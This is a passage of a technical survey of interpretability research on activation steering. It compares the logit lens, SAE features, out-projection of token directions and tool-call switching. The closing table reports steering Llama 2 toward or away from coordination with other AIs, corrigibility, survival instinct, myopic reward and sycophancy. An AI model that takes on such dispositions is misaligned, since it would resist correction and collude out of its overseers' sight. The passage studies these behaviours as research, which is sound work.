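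|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

The vectors rebuilt from 100 tokens matched their targets almost perfectly, yet on four tasks they did about as badly as GPT-J does on average with no vector. So the top words do not explain the effect for antonyms. Capitals are an exception, probably because fewer than 200 are in use and 100 tokens cover a large share of the possible answers. The answer to a capitalisation task can be almost any word, so its low score may partly reflect a list that was too short. The test rules out an explanation based on the top 100 words, but a preference spread over thousands of words could still explain the effect.

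The vectors rebuilt from all tokens recover most of the effect for antonyms and French, but this is not evidence for that broader explanation, because they would do so however the original vectors worked. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each token's score gives one linear equation in those 4,096 unknowns. Fifty thousand such equations are more than enough to determine the vector, apart from its length and a few other details that the decoding step discards. In the two-dimensional toy model, a vector that scores 2 for A and 0 for B must be (2, 0). A perfect match on all tokens would therefore recover a vector's direction even if the vector worked entirely through the middle layers. Matching only the top 100 tokens constrains the vector much less, since the other tokens only have to be improbable.

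The capitals result is a problem for the broader explanation. The vector rebuilt from all tokens had nearly the same token probabilities as the original, but its accuracy was 29 per cent, compared with 83 for the original. Small errors that hardly change the token scores may still have a large effect in the layers between the vector and the output. The rebuilt vector may also have had a different length, and both capitals results varied by 15 to 19 points between runs, so the drop below the 100-token version may not mean much.

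Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors worked best in the early and middle layers, and that their effect fell sharply in the late ones. If a vector worked by adding fixed token scores, it should also work in the late layers, where nothing can interfere with it. However, activations tend to grow with depth, so the same vector may have been too small to have much effect there.

They also combined vectors. Given a list of countries, one task is to name the capital of the first and another is to name the capital of the last. Both tasks have the same possible answers, so a general preference for capitals cannot distinguish them. They took the vector for naming the first country's capital, added the vector for copying the last item in a list, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60 per cent of the time,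 compared with 32 per cent when given ten worked examples. The vector therefore seems to encode a position in the list as well as a type of word. However, the last country is also the closest to the end of the prompt, so the model might choose it by default, and the same arithmetic gave the correct answer only 7 per cent of the time for antonyms and 6 per cent for French.

### Steering without a readable answer

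*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with the logit lens on a larger scale, using 12 tasks with eight wordings each and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each function vector was the difference in means between prompts with five worked examples and the same prompts without them. Nadaf added it at the last token and tried many layers and coefficients. For the lens test, Nadaf used the prompts without examples or steering and checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the top ten at any layer. Nadaf counted either method as successful if it was right more than 10 per cent of the time.

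Nadaf expected to find answers that the lens could read but steering could not produce. Only three of the 72 combinations of task and model fitted that description, while in ten, steering worked although the lens could not find the answer. The lens did not help predict whether steering would work, as steering succeeded in 58 of the 61 cases with a readable answer and in 10 of the 11 without one. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88 per cent with the best wording (66.5 per cent on average), while the lens found the right token in only 5.6 per cent of prompts.

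The answer might have been present in a form that the logit lens could not read. Nadaf first tried a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the unembedding matrix. Here the correction could only rescale and shift each coordinate, and it made the answer readable in 1 of 14 cases (this analysis counted 14 gaps, while the main one counted ten). Nadaf then trained a small neural network to predict the answers from the activations, and a control network to predict randomly reassigned answers. The first network beat the control on words it had not seen in training in five of the ten cases. In Gemma's instruction-tuned version, it found a word's first letter 91 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for the control and 8 per cent for the logit lens.

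Weaknesses in the test and the network help explain the other five cases. Three involve the colours of objects. There were only about eight possible colours, so a network that ignored the object could score well with ten guesses, and the control did at least as well as the real network. These results therefore can't show whether the activations contain the colour. The network was also generally poor at extracting information from activations. On past tenses in the base Llama model, it scored 5.6 per cent, while the logit lens scored 68 per cent.

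The main comparison has a more basic limit: at the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so a low score largely means that the unsteered model was not about to give the answer. The base Llama model named the capital only 8 per cent of the time without steering, so a low score was to be expected. Steering is meant to produce answers that the model would not otherwise give. A vector that only raised every capital from fiftieth to first in the model's ranking of next tokens would leave the same gap between the two measurements, so the gap is no evidence against the token reading.

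Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector, which is a fairer test. In Mistral's instruction-tuned version, the share of object colours that the lens detected rose from 1 to 92 per cent. In the base Llama model, it detected at most 7.8 per cent of the capitals at any layer, and Nadaf concludes that vectors in Llama work through changes in attention or in the MLPs that the lens does not detect. But if the steered model had given the capital as its next token, the lens should have detected it at the last layer. Unless the tokens were matched incorrectly, most of the correct answers must therefore have come at least one token later. The steering score counted an answer anywhere in the next five or so tokens, while the lens test counted it only if its first token came immediately. Llama and Mistral may differ mainly in how soon they give the answer.

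The counts also depend on whether accuracy is averaged over the eight wordings or taken from the best one. Nadaf defines successful steering by the average, but the published totals fit the best wording. For instance, the ten cases where only steering worked include naming an object's category with the base Llama model, which had an average of 8.5 per cent and a best score of 40. Using the averages from the same tables gives nine cases where only steering worked and eight where only the lens did. Three of those eight come from a sentiment task in which the lens had only two options, so guessing would clear the 10 per cent threshold. Without them the split is nine to five. This recount puts steering at some disadvantage, because the lens scores still appear to come from the best wording, but it makes the original ratio of ten to three look much less secure.

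Nadaf also applied the lens to the function vectors themselves, which gives better evidence of how they work. Even vectors with more than 90 per cent accuracy favoured mostly meaningless fragments. The past-tense vector for the base Llama model had "deo", "aber" and "aday" near the top, whereas Todd and colleagues had found past-tense verbs in GPT-J. Depending on the model, correct answers made up an average of only 0.3 to 3.5 per cent of the top 50 tokens. The lens ignores what later layers do with a vector, so most of these vectors' effect probably comes from those layers. However, as with the story genres, a component common to all prompts with examples could fill the top 50 and hide a smaller push towards the right words.

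### When readability does predict steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports the opposite result, a correlation between logit-lens accuracy and steerability that is among the best evidence for the token reading. Its Linear Accessibility Profile records how often the lens ranks the right answer first at each layer on unsteered prompts. The profile also includes the accuracy of a trained network and a measure of how strongly small random disturbances affect the output, but only the lens accuracy is meant to predict steering success.

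The main test used 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, metal or wood, and ancient or modern. Each vector was the difference in means between prompts with one chosen answer and prompts with other answers. The study measured how much adding the vector to the prompts with other answers raised the probability of the chosen token. On Gemma-2-2B, the lens was correct up to 41 per cent of the time for continents, and steering raised the chosen token's probability by 20 percentage points. For ancient or modern, the lens was never correct and steering had no effect.

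The effect of steering also depended on the layer. In a separate demonstration on the same model, adding a vector from London to Paris at layer 22 of 26 made the model write that Big Ben is in "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, where the lens could not read the answer, the same method left the text unchanged. A trained classifier could separate the target prompts from the others with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing, so having the information in the activations was not enough for steering to work. Choosing layers with the plain lens also worked better than using a tuned lens on four of five families of prompts, which makes sense if the vector acts through the unembedding matrix.

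Many concepts had a lens accuracy and a steering effect that were both close to zero, and these inflate the correlation. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10 per cent, the correlation fell from 0.86 to about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the three other models. Lens accuracy and steering also both improve with depth. After the study controlled for depth, the correlation across layers was 0.51.

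Odd and even numbers are an exception. The lens recovered the answer 27 per cent of the time on Gemma-2-2B, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. The vector ranked "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens. Even when the answer is readable in the activations, a vector built from the difference between two groups of prompts may not favour the right word.

### Features that promote their own words

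Sparse autoencoders offer another way to compare what a direction responds to with what it promotes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to choosing features for steering, though researchers usually rely on them. They studied features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and gave each feature two scores based on its top 20 tokens under the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among those 20. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," turned the feature up strongly, and measured how much probability the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens gained.

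Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. One feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had "primary" at the top of its logit-lens list. Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Similarly, the "wedding" vector made GPT-2-XL continue with words that often follow "wedding", such as "dress" and "photographer". By contrast, a feature at layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

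Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled steering success, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. But the team measured success by counting the feature's own top tokens in the generated text. The improvement is partly circular because the team had selected features that promote those tokens.

They also used AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Filtering features by output score raised the combined AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. This is better evidence because the judge does not count the feature's tokens. However, filtering also drops the concepts whose features score badly, so the higher average helps identify features that steer well but does not show that the method can steer every concept. Prompting the model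 instead scored about 1.07 at both layers.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) supports the narrower point that activation is a poor guide to how well a feature steers. Across several tasks and steering methods, the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour were not the best at producing it. For single features, then, an effect on matching output words is a useful sign of good steering. A readable word list alone is not enough, since the "primary" feature had one too.

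### Vectors for answers and vectors for tasks

Much of the conflict comes from the vectors' different purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* built each vector from prompts with one particular answer and measured the probability of that answer. Because the aim was to raise one token, the vector's relation to that token would be expected to predict success. Nadaf's vectors came from prompts with many different answers and had to make the model name Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. Raising a single token can't do that, so the answer has to come from the model's processing of each prompt.

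This also explains the difference in layers. A vector for a task has to be added before the layers that carry out the task, while a vector for an answer can be added after most of the computation is done. On capitals in the base Llama model, the best layer for a task vector was between 6 and 7 of 32 on average. The effect in the middle layers may be small partly because the London-to-Paris demonstration used a coefficient of 1, while Nadaf tried values up to 5.

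Differences in prompts and scoring account for some of the remaining disagreement. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the lens ranked the right answer first on up to 68 per cent of one study's geography prompts, which asked for countries, continents and languages. In the other study, it ranked the right capital in the top ten on only 5.6 per cent of prompts. Such a large gap within one model suggests that wording or token matching matters a great deal. Neither study tested the other's type of vector, so their results do not show how much of the disagreement would disappear under a common measure.

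The words a vector favours do not always show how well it steers. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops to reconsider an earlier step, and measured how strongly vectors from several layers favoured words associated with it. A vector from layer 10 of the base model did not favour those words, but adding it to the fine-tuned reasoning model made that model backtrack. Vectors from later layers did favour the words but steered less well.

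The list of words a vector favours is therefore most informative when the vector is meant to produce a particular word and is added in a late layer. A vector that steers a model towards a task or a habit of reasoning can work well with an unreadable list. Even when the list is readable, the vector may not need those words. Researchers can test this by projecting the words' directions out of the vector and checking whether it still works.

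## Does steering still work when the word-scoring part is removed?

Out-projection removes a word's output direction from a steering vector v and steers with the remainder, v − (v · u)u, where u is that direction scaled to length 1. For example, if v = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then v · u = 3 and the remainder is (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4). Adding v after the last layer would raise the word's score by 3, while adding the remainder would leave it unchanged. If the remainder still steers the model, the vector can steer without directly raising that word's score.

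The remainder is also shorter than the original vector (4 instead of 5), and this alone could weaken its effect. Researchers can correct for this by stretching it back to the original length, here to (0, 5). With real vectors the correction is usually small, because the squares of the two parts' lengths add up to the square of the original length. For example, removing a part 10 per cent as long as the vector leaves 99.5 per cent of its length.

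With several words, it is not enough to work out each word's part separately and subtract them all, because output directions overlap. Suppose v = (3, 4, 2) and two words have the output directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The separate parts are (3, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0). Subtracting both leaves (−3, 0, 2), which lowers the scores of both words. The correct remainder is (0, 0, 2), which has no part in the plane that the two directions span. If the directions are the rows of a matrix U, the general formula is

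v − Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁺Uv

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of inverse that still works when some directions are redundant. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses the same projection to remove several directions from a model's own activations.

The final normalisation makes it harder to remove the word-scoring part of a steering vector. After rescaling the final state, many models multiply each of its entries by a learned weight. The direction that raises a word's score is therefore the word's row in the unembedding matrix with each entry multiplied by the matching weight. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the raw row and this corrected direction is 0.81. If a researcher projected the raw row out of a vector lying exactly along the corrected direction, the vector would keep about a third of its effect on the word's score.

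The rescaling also depends on directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write almost entirely into such directions. They make the final state longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found a direction of this kind that strongly affected how spread out the model's predictions were. A remainder could also change this spread after out-projection, but this alone would not change which token ranks first.

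### Switching from one tool to another

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, applied out-projection at many depths. Their models received a list of tools and a request, such as a question about the weather in Tokyo, and had to name the right tool. The prompt included the opening of the call, so the model's next token began the tool's name.

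For each of 15 tools, the team computed a "tool vector" by averaging the residual stream at the last prompt token over two example requests. To switch a call from the weather tool to the translation tool, for example, they subtracted the weather vector from the translation vector, multiplied the difference by 0.7 and added the result once, at the last prompt token. They tested each of the 210 ordered pairs of tools on a request they had not used to build the vectors. In eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering at the last layer produced the target tool's full name in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1 per cent of pairs.

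A last-layer vector can only change token scores, so these results could not distinguish the two readings. The team therefore rebuilt the vectors at eight depths in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each depth they compared the steering vector with three others of the same length. The first was random. The second was the difference between the output directions of the first tokens in the two tools' names, which contains only word scores. The third was the steering vector with its component along that difference removed. The table shows how many of 210 calls switched at each of four depths, using a list of tools whose names all start with different tokens.

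| Model | Layer | Steering vector | After out-projection | Output directions only | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23 | 170 | 101 | 203 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 184 | 46 | 210 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 (last) | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28 | 183 | 147 | 175 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 32 | 189 | 37 | 205 | 2 |
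| Qwen 3 4B | 35 (last) | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 160 | 130 | 197 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 166 | 69 | 209 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 (last) | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

At the last layer, the output directions alone switched every call, and projecting them out of the steering vector destroyed its effect. Between 50 and 70 per cent of the way through the network, the steering vector worked better than the output directions and lost little of its effect when they were projected out. The change between these patterns is gradual. In Gemma, projecting out the output directions reduced the number of calls the vector switched by 6 per cent at layer 20, 41 per cent at layer 23 and 75 per cent at layer 26.

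Steering also works poorly at the layers that most favour the concept reading. Gemma's vector switched 51 per cent of calls at layer 20 and 89 per cent at the last layer, while Llama's switched 30 per cent at layer 16 and 79 per cent at the last. Wu and colleagues chose these middle layers because the steering vector's lead over the output direction was largest there, which could exaggerate the lead. However, the steering vector still outperformed the output direction in all three models when they tested the same layers on different requests.

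### Removing every tool's name

A vector without the two tools' output directions could still work through the names of the other thirteen tools. To test this, Wu and colleagues projected out the directions of all fifteen names, after correcting them for the weights in the final normalisation. They used 30 pairs and a coefficient of 1, and a call counted as switched if the model wrote the start of the target tool's name. In Gemma 3 4B, the vector switched 97 per cent of calls at layer 21 both before and after the removal. At the last layer, the removal cut switching from 100 per cent to 0. After the removal, Qwen's vector still switched 93 per cent of calls at layer 28, the same as before, and Llama's still switched 93 per cent at layer 21, but both fell to 0 at the last layer.

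The team repeated the test on all 210 pairs with new requests, rescaled remainders and full-name scoring. At the chosen middle layers, the vectors kept 92 to 100 per cent of their switches. At the last layer, no model switched more than two calls.

The last-layer result also shows that a vector's effect can depend on a small part of it. When the team removed only the target name's direction, the remainder kept more than 98 per cent of the vector's length on average. Yet in Qwen this cut switching from 93 per cent to 0. In Gemma, 30 per cent of calls still switched, and in Llama 20 per cent did, presumably because the remainder still lowered the original tool's score enough for the target to overtake it.

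This also explains a result that seems to count against the token reading. When the team raised the target tool's first-token score directly instead of adding a vector, even an increase of 20 switched only 23 per cent of calls in Gemma and 67 per cent in Qwen. Steering switched 80 and 93 per cent by the same measure. But steering also lowers the original tool's score, which is a change to word scores too, so the comparison only rules out the idea that steering works by modestly boosting one word.

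### Does the model use the same direction?

To test whether the model's own activations move along the steering vector, Wu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on two requests of equal length that called for different tools and recorded the difference between its activations at the last prompt token. They then added to the first run either the whole difference or only the part along the steering vector, which they had built from other requests. They measured how much of the gap between the two runs' first-token scores each addition closed.

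At layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole difference closed 76 per cent of the gap. The part along the steering vector closed 35 per cent and the rest of the difference closed 20 per cent. A random vector as long as the part along the steering vector had practically no effect. Across five models, the whole difference closed at least a fifth of the gap at 29 layers. At these layers, the part along the steering vector had 30 to 84 per cent of the whole difference's effect. It also had more effect per unit of length than the rest of the difference, though at two layers the advantage was less than 10 per cent.

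Ordinary requests therefore move the model's state along the steering vector, and that movement affects which tool the model chooses. The rest of the difference also has a substantial effect, so this movement falls well short of explaining the whole choice. Patching also helps explain why no vector worked in the early layers. At layer 13 of Gemma, patching in even the whole difference had no effect, so information about the tool had apparently not yet reached the last prompt token.

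A small test suggests that the direction doesn't represent only the topic of the request. The team kept each request the same but deleted the tool it needed from the list, and the models chose a replacement in 35 cases. In the middle layers, the state after the deletion was closest to the replacement's tool vector in 16 of those cases, while the state before the deletion was closest to it in 8. The state therefore depends partly on which tools are available. None of this distinguishes a representation of a tool from a plan to write the tool's name, because the patching test also measured its effect by the scores of names.

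### Changing the names

Several of the study's other experiments favour the token reading. In one, Wu and colleagues replaced the tools' names with "tool_00" to "tool_14" and kept their descriptions. Steering switched 187 to 209 of the 210 pairs in seven models with the readable names, but at most 2 with the anonymous ones. In another, they shuffled the readable names among the tools, so that the weather tool could have the translation tool's name. In five of seven models, steering followed the name printed on the list rather than the name a reader would expect for that tool.

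Both experiments add the vector at the last layer, where it can only affect the first token of the name. All the anonymous names share that token, so steering could not have worked with them even if the model represented every tool well in its middle layers. A last-layer vector also has to favour whatever name the model is about to write, so the experiment with shuffled names could not show whether a vector added earlier follows the tool or its label. Running both experiments at layer 20 of Gemma would be much more informative, but the paper reports no such run.

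The same limit affects real tool names. Four tools on the original list begin with "get", including "get_weather" and "get_news". With last-layer steering, none of the eight main models switched between any two of them. The models wrote "get", as they would have without steering, and then completed the original name. This caps the number of possible switches at 165 of 210. The three best models reached 161 to 163, so almost all of their failures came from shared first tokens.

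The result was the same on ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces, again at the last layer. The test list had three tools in each of five domains, and tools from one domain shared a first token. Steering never switched the model's call from one tool to another in the same domain. For switches between domains, the team also built vectors from domain averages, which contain no information about individual tools. These vectors produced the same text as the full vectors in 88 of 90 cases.

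Shared first tokens seem to matter less in the middle layers. In Gemma, steering at the last layer produced 187 switches with the list of distinct first tokens and 119 with the original list. At layer 20, the counts were 108 and 92. In Qwen, the count fell from 188 to 150 at the last layer, with no drop at layer 24. A vector added earlier can also influence the rest of the name. But many calls fail to switch at the middle layers for other reasons, and the published counts don't separate the pairs that share a first token.

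The experiment on languages does not distinguish between the two readings. Vectors built from English requests also switched 90 to 100 per cent of calls when the requests were in Chinese, Japanese, French or Spanish, with ten pairs per language. But the tool names and definitions stayed in English, so the model had to write the same tokens whatever the language of the request. A vector that only made those tokens more likely would have transferred as well as one that captured a shared concept. The paper does not state which layer this experiment used.

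### The word "Imagine"

Tool names suit out-projection unusually well because a call has a single correct first token, whereas a style of writing can begin in many ways. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, built a vector that makes models explain things by analogy. It is the average activation at the end of prompts that ask for an analogy, minus the average for prompts that ask for a literal or technical explanation. Xu took the topics from Reddit questions, using 600 to build the vector and keeping 300 for the final test.

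At high coefficients, the vector broke the models' output. Asked about the handshake that opens an internet connection, Gemma-2-9B wrote "imagine" over and over. At a coefficient of 2, the word appeared between 37 and 40 times in Gemma, up from at most 2, and 4 times in Llama-3.1-8B, up from at most 1. The part of the vector along the output direction of "Imagine" was 10 per cent as long as the whole vector in Gemma and 8 per cent in Llama. The parts along "Think", "analogy" and "like" were shorter.

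Xu projected these words out of the steering vector, which shortened it by 1 to 5 per cent. At the same coefficient, the cleaned vector produced 92 per cent fewer uses of "imagine" than the original in Gemma and 75 per cent fewer in Llama. At coefficients between 0.5 and 1, where steering worked well, the cleaned vector did about as well as the original.

Xu tested the cleaned vector on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its analogy, its fluency and how well it addressed the question. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the vector at layer 18 of 42 raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53 and a combined score from 3.22 to 3.94. Asking for an analogy in the prompt worked better than steering, with a combined score of 4.54. Fifteen human raters judged 30 topics across three models and saw a larger effect. On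 average, they gave 1.32 to the ordinary answers, 3.16 to the steered ones and 3.80 to those that followed an explicit request.

The controls, all on Gemma-2-9B, support the same conclusion. Random vectors of the same length left the combined score at about 3.22. Subtracting the vector lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41. The main text describes the subtraction test as using prompts that invite analogies, but the appendix describes literal prompts. On those, the number of words typical of analogies fell from one or two to none. Xu also applied the vector to creative writing prompts to check that it did not just make the language plainer. The outputs became slightly longer, used more analogies and stayed fluent.

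Xu's controls don't include steering with the output direction of "Imagine" alone, a comparison that Wu and colleagues made at every layer, so we don't know how much of the analogy score that word could produce. A response that opens with "Imagine" is likely to continue with an analogy, and Xu acknowledges that the scoring model may give higher scores for the surface signs of an analogy.

Out-projection also helped less than the drop in "imagine" suggests. On the 300 test topics, the Gemma models' scores still collapsed at coefficients of 1.5 and above with the cleaned vector. At 3 and above, the vector could make models repeat "Okay" or "picture", so the repetition of "imagine" was evidently just one symptom of steering too strongly. Xu's appendix also sums a separate projection for each word, the shortcut that overcorrects when output directions overlap. Some of the fall in "imagine" may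 therefore have come from the vector actively discouraging the word.

Removing a part of the vector can shorten it only slightly and still greatly weaken its effect. In the tool-calling results, a removal that shortened the vector by less than 2 per cent at the last layer of Qwen took away the entire effect. Xu therefore can't infer from the small loss of length that the vector is mainly semantic, with only a minor part tied to particular words. Nor does a 5 per cent loss of length mean that the removed part is small. If the removal is a true projection, that part is 31 per cent as long as the original vector. The cleaned vector still worked at moderate coefficients, which is better evidence for the concept reading.

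Xu also built analogy vectors for the base version of each model, before instruction tuning. Steering worked poorly on the Gemma base models, with combined scores of 1.36 to 1.88, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 3.05, almost as high as its tuned version. Xu concludes that the direction exists in every base model and that exposure to instructions determines how well it steers. But subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, so finding one does not show that the model represents analogies. The Gemma base models were also bad at following instructions, which lowers the combined score regardless of the vector's effect.

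### An indirect route to the same word

Xu's sample outputs show the main weakness of out-projection, because the models still wrote "Imagine" even though the vector no longer favoured it directly. The paper prints one answer from each of the seven models, all steered with the cleaned vector. Three answers open with "Imagine" and three with "Think of".

Out-projection removes only a vector's direct effect on a word's score, and later layers can restore some of what it removes. In the earlier example, v = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0). If a later layer adds half of the second entry to the first, the original vector raises the word's score by 5, with 3 coming directly and 2 through that layer. Out-projection leaves (0, 4), which the layer turns into (2, 4), so the score still rises by 2.

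At the earlier layer, the direction that fully accounts for the word's score is therefore (1, 0.5) and not (1, 0). Projecting v off this direction leaves (−1, 2), which the layer turns into (0, 2), with no effect on the word. Real layers are not this simple, but researchers can approximate their effect with a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each entry of the final state changes when an entry of an earlier state changes slightly. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages this matrix over many prompts and positions. As *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) sets out, the word's direction at the earlier layer is then

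d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

where J is the averaged Jacobian and u the word's output direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes such directions as the model's disposition to say each word.

These directions work well as steering vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested them about halfway through 19 language models, adding them at almost every position. In 18 of the models, adding a word's direction made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for at least 92 per cent of the words tested. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52 per cent at that depth and 98.7 per cent at a later layer. So a middle layer can have its own direction for saying a particular word, even where the ordinary output direction has little effect.

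This makes the middle-layer results of Wu and colleagues less decisive. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix, and earlier layers may store the same content along other directions. At layer 20 of Gemma, the output directions switched only 37 of 210 calls, even when scaled to the steering vector's full length. Removing the vector's small component along them could therefore hardly have weakened the steering much, whichever reading is correct. The remainder might represent the translation tool, or it might be how that layer promotes the word "translate".

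There is some evidence that different vectors can shift the output in a similar way. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as in Qwen, Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained at most layers produced similar average shifts in the final state. Those vectors were for mathematics, and nobody has traced the tool or analogy vectors in this way.

A stricter test would project out the Jacobian-lens directions of the tool names at a middle layer and steer with what is left. If steering still worked, the evidence against the token reading would be stronger than it is now, though an averaged Jacobian could still miss effects that occur only in certain contexts. If steering failed, the result would be ambiguous, because a representation of the translation tool should itself make the model more likely to write "translate". It would therefore have a component along that word's direction, and removing that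 direction would also remove part of the concept.

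## Do the training examples teach a behaviour or an answer format?

A difference-in-means vector contains everything that differs, on average, between its two sets of examples. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a formality vector by contrasting prompts such as "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts also differ in medium and audience, so the vector includes those differences too. In image generation, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) reports that an age vector made by contrasting a young woman with an old man also changed people's gender. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLexSteer* that length, sentence structure, shared words and answer format can get into a vector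 in the same way.

Using pairs that differ as little as possible removes differences in topic and length, but it can tie the concept to a single word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which are identical up to the last word. Every positive example ends in "happy", so the pairs can't show whether the resulting vector represents the emotion or the word.

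Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem by using a letter to stand for the answer. The two examples in a pair contain the same question and options and differ only in the final letter. However, *AmbiSteer* (2026) notes that the vector then comes from a different format than the free text it will later steer. Pairs of full responses don't have this mismatch, but the responses in each pair differ in length and wording.

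### How letters cancel out

Suppose the activation at the answer letter has two entries. The first is 1 after "A" and −1 after "B". The second is 1 if the chosen answer shows the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. If A is always the answer that shows the behaviour, every pair contributes

(1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2)

and the vector is as much about the letter as about the behaviour. If the layer does not represent the behaviour at all, the second entry is always 0 and the vector is (2, 0), which stands for "A" and nothing else. It would still get excellent results on test questions where A is always the matching answer.

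Now suppose B is the matching answer in half the questions. Those pairs contribute (−1, 1) − (1, −1) = (−2, 2), and the average over all pairs is (0, 2), so the letter cancels out. If A were the matching answer in 80% of the questions, the vector would be (1.2, 2). Assigning the letters at random leaves a small letter component by chance, typically about 0.06 with 1,000 pairs.

A vector can also pick up answer labels from the way researchers choose the examples. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors built by contrasting a model's successes and failures at judging how two sentences are related. On contradictory sentences, the models succeeded almost exactly when they wrote "contradiction" and failed when they wrote "entailment", so the vector was bound to capture a preference between the two labels. The study's remedies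 are to balance successes and failures within each class, swap the labels, or project out the labels' output directions.

### The Llama 2 experiments

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from activations at the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A consents and option B does not. The team ran the model on each question twice, once with each letter at the end, and recorded the residual stream at that letter. They averaged the differences over 290 to 1,000 questions per behaviour, then added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

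A letter can carry information about a behaviour because of what the model writes next. Given either letter, Llama 2 usually went on to justify that answer, even if it would not normally choose it. The activations at the letter may therefore already reflect whether the text that follows will agree with the user or object. Plots of the activations support this. The activations for "A" and "B" were separate at every layer, but those for matching and non-matching answers separated only about a third of the way through the network. For refusal in the smaller model, this separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. In the two-entry example, the second entry is close to zero before this separation.

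The team tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. They included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), corrigibility (accepting correction or modification) and myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). Steering worked best at layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. The table shows the smaller model's results at layer 13. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, and the free-text figures are GPT-4's ratings from 0 to 10.

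| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, unsteered | Choice, +1 | Free text, −1 | Free text, unsteered | Free text, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
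| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
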